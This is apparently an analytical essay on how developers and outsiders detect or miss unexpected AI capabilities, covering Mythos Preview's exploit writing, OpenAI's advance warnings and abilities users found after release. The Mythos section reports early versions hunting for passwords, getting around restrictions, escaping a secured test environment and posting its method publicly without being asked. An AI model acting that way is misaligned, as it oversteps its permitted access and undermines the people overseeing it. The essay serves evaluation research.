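Detection worked better. Anthropic found the ability within the six weeks between the start of internal use and the April announcement, and changed its release plans in response. Its safety framework did not require the change, because the framework's thresholds cover other dangers. Anthropic notes in the system card that those thresholds were not the reason it restricted the model. The outcome depended on staff testing for the ability and on the company choosing to act.

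In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) point out that the most concerning behavior surfaced only after the 24-hour review, during six weeks of monitored use by staff. Early versions searched for passwords they had not been given and found ways around restrictions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff, and testing before public release came too late to prevent that risk.

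### How far the model was ahead of the trend

Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe Mythos Preview is exceptional, so outside measurements matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single scale, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general capabilities index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached the same score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at about the same time as Mythos Preview, was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

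A developer that had followed this trend and prepared safeguards seven months early would have been just in time. But no one could have followed it in March 2026, because Epoch AI's scale relies partly on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which did not exist yet. The older tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic gave it on each of ten attempts.

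According to Epoch AI, some people thought the claims were exaggerated because some published comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Anyone who had tested only the early version would have judged the release to be close to the trend.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions and published the first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

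AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the second round, in which a newer version completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six successes on the company attack could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The success on the second simulation and Epoch AI's comparison make a real improvement more likely.

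Both simulations lacked active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but AISI can't say how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI later ranked the two models' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

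The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked internet program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages at this task were fewer false reports and better judgment of which flaws were serious. This fits Anthropic's March description of Opus 4.6.

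### Whether Anthropic intended the ability

Exploit writing may not have been a by-product. The model's scores improved much more in cybersecurity than in most other areas. A jump concentrated in one area often follows training aimed at it, as Minerva's did in mathematics. Hacking is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether an attack worked. A company that tests all its models for hacking ability already has many of the exercises it would need for such training.

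This evidence is circumstantial. General improvements could produce the same pattern, because small gains at each step compound over a long attack. GPT-5.5 also rose above the trend at about the same time, which suggests the cause was not unique to Anthropic. However, both companies could have added similar training.

Anthropic's earlier statements show how blurred the line is between trained and unintended abilities. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) calls its models' hacking skills by-products of making them generally useful. But it also says that a research team deliberately improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 at finding flaws, fixing them and probing simulated systems for weaknesses, while avoiding work that clearly favored attackers, such as writing advanced exploits. If Anthropic did similar work on Mythos Preview, it could truthfully say that it had not trained the model to write exploits,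 even though it had trained closely related skills. For example, crashing a program to confirm a suspected flaw is a first step toward an exploit.

Developers can also reduce a model's hacking ability. Anthropic says it experimented with doing this selectively while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released the week after announcing Mythos Preview. Once a company can raise or lower an ability, the level in a finished model is partly the company's choice, even if nobody aimed for that exact level.

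Outsiders can't tell from testing the model whether Anthropic intended an ability, because the scores would be the same either way. They would need a list of the training tasks and the rules for rewarding success. In the system card, Anthropic says only that it trained the model on a mix of public information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and then did "substantial post-training". It attributes the model's faster general progress to specific advances by its human researchers, but has shared further details only with selected reviewers.

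Even with a complete list of tasks, people could disagree about what counts as explicit training, because ordinary programming exercises include repairing security flaws. The cleanest test would be to train a second copy of the model without any security-related tasks and compare the two, but only Anthropic could do that, and it would be expensive.

If the ability to write exploits came from general progress in programming, forecasters should look for it in every developer's next strong programming model. If Anthropic trained for it, forecasters would learn more by asking developers what they plan to train for.

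### OpenAI's advance warnings

OpenAI has warned about models' capabilities before announcing the models, and possibly before they existed. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), it said it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology (meaningful help for novices), which o3 had not reached.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gave a second warning in December. Scores on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give substantial help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity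 risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the rise particularly to models' ability to work on their own for longer.

OpenAI used the time these early warnings gave it to develop monitoring, arrange for outside experts to attack its safeguards, and plan a program that would give its strongest hacking tools only to approved defenders.

However, these warnings are hard to score as forecasts. The biology warning names an ability and a level but gives no date or probability. The cybersecurity warning is mostly a planning rule, and no result could disprove the statement that a model "could" reach High. The puzzle scores also gave the cybersecurity warning limited support. The latest model already scores 76%, so scores will soon reach the maximum, and a perfect score would not establish that a model can break into a well-defended system.

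Events moved in the direction OpenAI expected. It raised its biology rating to High before the end of 2025, and it treated both GPT-5.5 and a related model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as High in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's company attack in 3 of 10 attempts. But OpenAI was well placed to forecast the rise in cybersecurity ability because it was deliberately causing part of it. In the December warning, the company said it was investing in making its models better at defensive security work, and it acknowledged that attackers and defenders often use the same knowledge and techniques.

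### A cautious rating and a measured effect

OpenAI made the biology forecast, ran the tests and decided when a model had reached High. It said its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons, but that it wanted to prepare anyway because the stakes were so high. A company with this policy will rate a model as High when it can't rule out the danger. That is sensible for choosing safeguards, but it makes the rating poor evidence that the forecast was right.

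Active Site's laboratory trial comes closer to measuring the effect itself. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Among the 153 novices in the trial, those who could use models from mid-2025, when OpenAI gave its warning, did no better than those who had only the internet.

The trial does not prove that the rating was wrong, because so few people succeeded in either group that it probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. Later models are also much more capable, and making a weapon would take more than laboratory work. But anyone scoring OpenAI's forecast should separate "treated as High", which has happened, from "shown to help novices", for which the trial found no evidence.

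The evidence about Mythos Preview is much stronger than any comparable evidence in biology, in large part because exploits are much easier to score. A program can check whether an exploit gave the attacker control, and other testers can repeat the attempt.

### Voice imitation in GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o can listen and speak directly, without first converting speech to text. In the model's August 2024 system card, OpenAI reported that on rare occasions during testing, GPT-4o had unexpectedly replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to.

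The ability is easy to understand in hindsight, because a model that learns to continue recordings of conversations must be able to continue any of the voices in them. OpenAI responded by allowing only a few preset voices and adding a separate program that stops the output if the voice departs from the chosen one. The company reported that its testers had noticed the ability, so this is an example of detection rather than forecasting.

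Testers can discover an ability like GPT-4o's voice imitation by using the model a lot and paying attention, but they would have been much more likely to miss Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits if nobody had asked it for one.

### Why self-reported successes mislead

Developers can report only the surprises they know about, and they choose which of those to publish. Suppose a model has ten unexpected abilities. The developer finds six before release and announces all of them, and users discover one of the other four over the next year. The public record will then contain six catches and one miss, an apparent success rate of 86%, although the developer caught 60%.

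A developer may also have reasons to exaggerate. By saying that a model is too dangerous to release, it tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and it can easily call an ability surprising if nobody wrote down beforehand what they expected. Outside tests can correct exaggerated claims about an ability, as Epoch AI's analysis did for the claim about finding flaws, but they can't account for cases that developers never report.

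Developers' self-reports sometimes include unflattering facts. Anthropic volunteered that early versions of Mythos Preview had posed risks it did not recognize when staff began using them. But readers depend on the company to make such admissions, and they could not see much of the evidence for its main claim. More than 99% of the software flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired when it announced the model, so it had to withhold details that would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

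Their partial solution was to publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld document, a short code calculated from the text that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that the document hasn't changed. Developers could do the same with forecasts. Before training a model, a company could write down which abilities it expects and how likely each one is, publish the hash, and later release the document with the model's test results. Outsiders could then count the false alarms and misses as well as the successes for the abilities the company tested. For other abilities, they would have to wait until users found them.

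## Abilities discovered after release

Users and outside researchers have repeatedly found abilities in models that were already public, sometimes within a day of release. The developer may never have tested for the ability, may have tested with elicitation too weak to reveal it, or may have known about it and not disclosed it. If the developer has published nothing, outsiders usually can't tell whether it never tested for the ability or tested and didn't report the results.

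| Ability | Model and release | Public discovery | Explanation the record best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | GPT-3, June 2020 | By July 2020 | No published test, though OpenAI may have known |
| Reasoning in steps | GPT-3, June 2020 | July 2020 | Weak elicitation |
| Playing chess | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, September 18, 2023 | The same day | Weak elicitation of earlier models |
| Locating photos | o3, April 16, 2025 | Within two days | Known and reported in a weaker form |
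| Naming a text's author | Claude Opus 4.7, April 16, 2026 | The next day | Unclear |

### Code writing in GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 reported scores on dozens of tests, none of which measured programming. By July, people with early access were sharing examples of the model turning plain-English comments into short programs.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's "early investigation" of GPT-3 found it could write simple programs from written descriptions, although it "was not explicitly trained for code generation". The paper introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) attributes GPT-3's ability to its training text, which happened to include code alongside descriptions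 of what the code should do.

GPT-3's ability to write code was weak. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex, GPT-3 solved 0% and Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem. The only GPT-3 size they name with this result has 12 billion parameters, so the 175-billion-parameter model that people were using may have done somewhat better. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data was 8% code, solved 11.4%.

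Users were sharing their best results in July 2020, which helps explain the excitement despite a score near zero. In the discussion of an early experiment, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, one commenter predicted that the most popular examples would be those that best hid how much work the human had done in the prompt. Another had tried to reproduce some celebrated demonstrations and got far less impressive results.

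OpenAI may have known about the ability before users did. It collected the code for Codex in May 2020, the month it published the GPT-3 paper, so it was already interested in programming. But Chen and colleagues don't date their early investigation, so we can conclude only that there was no published test.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case of weak elicitation. OpenAI tested the model's arithmetic by asking for the answer alone, and it did badly on harder problems such as multiplication. Gwern reports in *NN Inner Monologue* that in July 2020, users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, got the model to solve problems it had failed when asked directly. They did this by staging a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem one step at a time. Gwern describes the technique as "not predicted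 but discovered empirically after model release".

Wei, Wang and colleagues measured the effect much later, in January 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave models eight solved problems with the reasoning written out, followed by a new problem. A GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters solved 46.9% of the school math problems in GSM8K, up from 15.6%, with no change to its weights. OpenAI had trained this version to follow instructions, so the gain on the original 2020 model might have been different.

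Google's LaMDA scored 6.5% on the same problems with ordinary prompts and 14.3% when the examples in the prompt gave the reasoning before the answer. When the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, or replaced it with a row of dots, the score stayed at about 6%.

A developer that first tried the technique on small models would have dropped it. Prompting the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT model to write out its steps lowered its score from 4.0% to 2.4%, because small models produced fluent but illogical reasoning. Even with a large model, success could depend on who wrote the prompt. Two members of Wei's team couldn't get a model to reverse a list of five items with the examples they wrote, but the model did the task perfectly with a third member's examples.

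Users discovered chain-of-thought prompting within a month or two, but the paper on it came 19 months after GPT-3's. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, takes this delay as a sign that nobody may be able to evaluate models reliably before release. Most of the delay was the time academic researchers took to catch up with users. The worry is still reasonable, because OpenAI's testers could have found the ability only by thinking of the technique first.

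### Chess in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct

OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as a model for following written instructions. On the day of its release, a user reported that it played chess at about 1800 Elo (Slatton, 2023). (On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.) The model beat the chess program Stockfish at a level rated 1700 and lost to it at 2000. In *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023), it played at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal. No chess results from OpenAI for this model are known.

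Slatton had earlier concluded that GPT models couldn't play chess after GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when Slatton described the board in detail and asked for step-by-step reasoning. After the new result, Slatton blamed the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Other evidence suggested that people had been prompting badly. Videos of ChatGPT making absurd illegal moves were popular, but *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reported that it could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt.

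GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played chess best when it was given a complete record of the game in standard notation to continue. Carlini tested it on puzzles in which the same position had been reached either through normal play or through a legal but bizarre series of moves. The model solved only half as many puzzles when the moves were bizarre. Carlini couldn't tell whether it was imitating the weak players such a record implies or had lost track of the board. In either case, a tester who described the position in words would probably have underestimated the model.

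Chess may have been an intended capability. The programmer Willison (2024) quotes a paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, three months after the discovery, which says that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only from players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct learned from a similar collection, its rating of about 1800 is not surprising. Someone at OpenAI also cared enough about the quality of the chess to filter the games. That doesn't prove that anyone tested the finished model, and Slatton couldn't get GPT-4 to play, even though it is the model known to have trained on these games.

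Willison also describes later experiments in which a model played chess much better when the prompt included three worked examples, or when the model repeated all the previous moves before choosing the next one.

### Photo geolocation in o3

Two days after OpenAI released o3, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that users had discovered the model could often work out where a photo was taken. The article warned that a stalker could use this to find a person from an Instagram story.

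OpenAI had written about the same ability a year and a half earlier in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covered the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. OpenAI warned that people could use the model to locate someone who didn't want to be found, but said that it usually couldn't narrow a photo's location down further than the city. Outside OpenAI, Mendes studied the ability in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation* (2024), collecting 1,000 conversations in which people asked this model about an image's location and labeling how precise a location it revealed at each turn.

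The change was in how o3 used the image. The model can crop and transform a picture while reasoning, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2025). Willison watched it crop a single photo 25 times, for example to get a closer look at a license plate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed the same photo in "a small to mid-sized California coastal town", and Gemini 2.5 Pro confidently named the wrong restaurant.

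The closest thing to a controlled measurement is a five-round match, reported by Willison, between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr. The model won narrowly on points, although its guess was better in only two rounds. It also detected false GPS coordinates that Patterson had planted in an image file. Five rounds against one person can show that o3 was good at this, but not how good. The comparison included no older model, so it can't show how much o3 had improved.

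In its response, OpenAI listed "identifying locations in emergency response" as a use of the new models. It also said it had trained them to refuse requests for private information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. Most of these measures concern the identity of people in a photo, but users had discovered that the models could work out where a photo was taken.

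OpenAI had already reported the geolocation ability, but its strength surprised people. A developer can underestimate any ability that it tested once and found to be limited. The 2023 finding about cities applied to one model with one set of tools, and it stopped being a useful guide once a later model could zoom in.

### Author identification in Claude Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper privately tested new models by pasting in some of her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) quotes her announcement that a model had finally passed. Piper's article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also named her as the author of a film review, a school progress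 report, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She got the same answer for the column on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface for programmers, so the model wasn't reading her name from her account.

Piper had given earlier models the same kind of test, so she had their failures to compare with. A week before, Claude Opus 4.6 had firmly attributed the film review to someone else.

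Other writers got similar results, though not reliably. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that a model identified the columnist Megan McArdle from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that he was identified too, although he calls himself a very minor internet personality. One of Piper's readers at first got only wrong names, then realized that most came from a list of favorite writers in the reader's settings. When Piper tried passages by friends who had published little, the model failed to identify them but sometimes named a mutual friend.

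Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) followed with a large measurement in November. In *Frontier models need only one text*, they gave models a single text, but no web access or list of candidates. One of the researchers had helped run ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, so they could test models on 15,136 of its anonymous reviews, which had never been public.

| Model | Reviews whose author it named correctly |
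|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

All five models are newer than Opus 4.7, so these results don't show how strong the ability was in April, but they do explain why the early reports conflicted. Fable 5.2 named the Reddit users behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 recent posts in a forum, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Success depends on how much of a person's writing was in the training data. An Anthropic employee who had published nothing could have run Piper's test before release and found no sign of the ability.

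The results also depended on how the researchers ran the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they used the API. For accounts that the model knew only slightly, raising its reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its accuracy from 8% to 38%.

It is unclear from the public discussion whether Anthropic knew that Opus 4.7 could identify authors, or had tested for it. The model's system card is 232 pages long, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Claude knows who you are* recalls that the Opus 4.6 card described the model recognizing a native Russian speaker from a few bland words, which would be a published hint of a related skill. In the thread under a follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a well-known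 blogger says that Claude models had been able to identify them since Opus 4.5, so the ability may have gone largely unnoticed through two releases.

The ability to identify a text's author was probably a by-product of pretraining. Text on the internet often carries its author's name, and a model that can tell who is writing has a better chance of predicting the next word. But outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic trained for it, just as they can't rule that out for exploit writing in Mythos Preview.

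The follow-up post covers the next model, Opus 4.8, which refused the task more often and never identified the post's author. Some commenters thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, and others thought the model had become worse in general. Opus 4.8 kept some of the ability, since it named the blogger from 500 words of an unpublished post.

Desai and colleagues also found an ability that someone could have forecast by extrapolating a trend. Researchers had long dismissed the idea of asking a chatbot whether an AI wrote a text. The team asked 72 models from the past two years whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had supplied its wording. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Fable 5.2 91%. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the models' general ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. As with the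 virology test, nobody had been plotting the trend.

### Why these cases yield no failure rate

Nobody can use a list of discoveries to calculate how often developers miss an ability, partly because people rarely publish their failed searches. Suppose that users have written blog posts about five unreported abilities they found in a model. If they looked for 50, one search in ten succeeded, and if they looked for 5,000, one in a thousand did, but readers would see the same five posts in either case.

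Slatton looked for chess ability in GPT-4 with some care and found none, but a related model later played well. Failed searches like this are rarely published, and this one illustrates why even a complete count of them would be unreliable.

Calculating a failure rate for developers would also require counting the abilities that nobody has found, which leave no record. The number that people do find depends heavily on who is looking. A hundred million users will find more abilities in a model than a thousand users will in another, even if both developers tested equally well. It also isn't obvious what to count as one missed ability, since writing code could count once or once for every programming language.

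Developers could get a partial estimate of how many abilities remain undiscovered by borrowing a method that biologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same model separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 unlisted abilities, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of everything, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

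The method assumes that the teams search independently, but in practice both would try the obvious things first. If that raised the overlap from 10 to 14, the estimated total would fall to about 21, the number the teams had already found between them. They would wrongly conclude that almost nothing was left to find, because they had looked in the same places.
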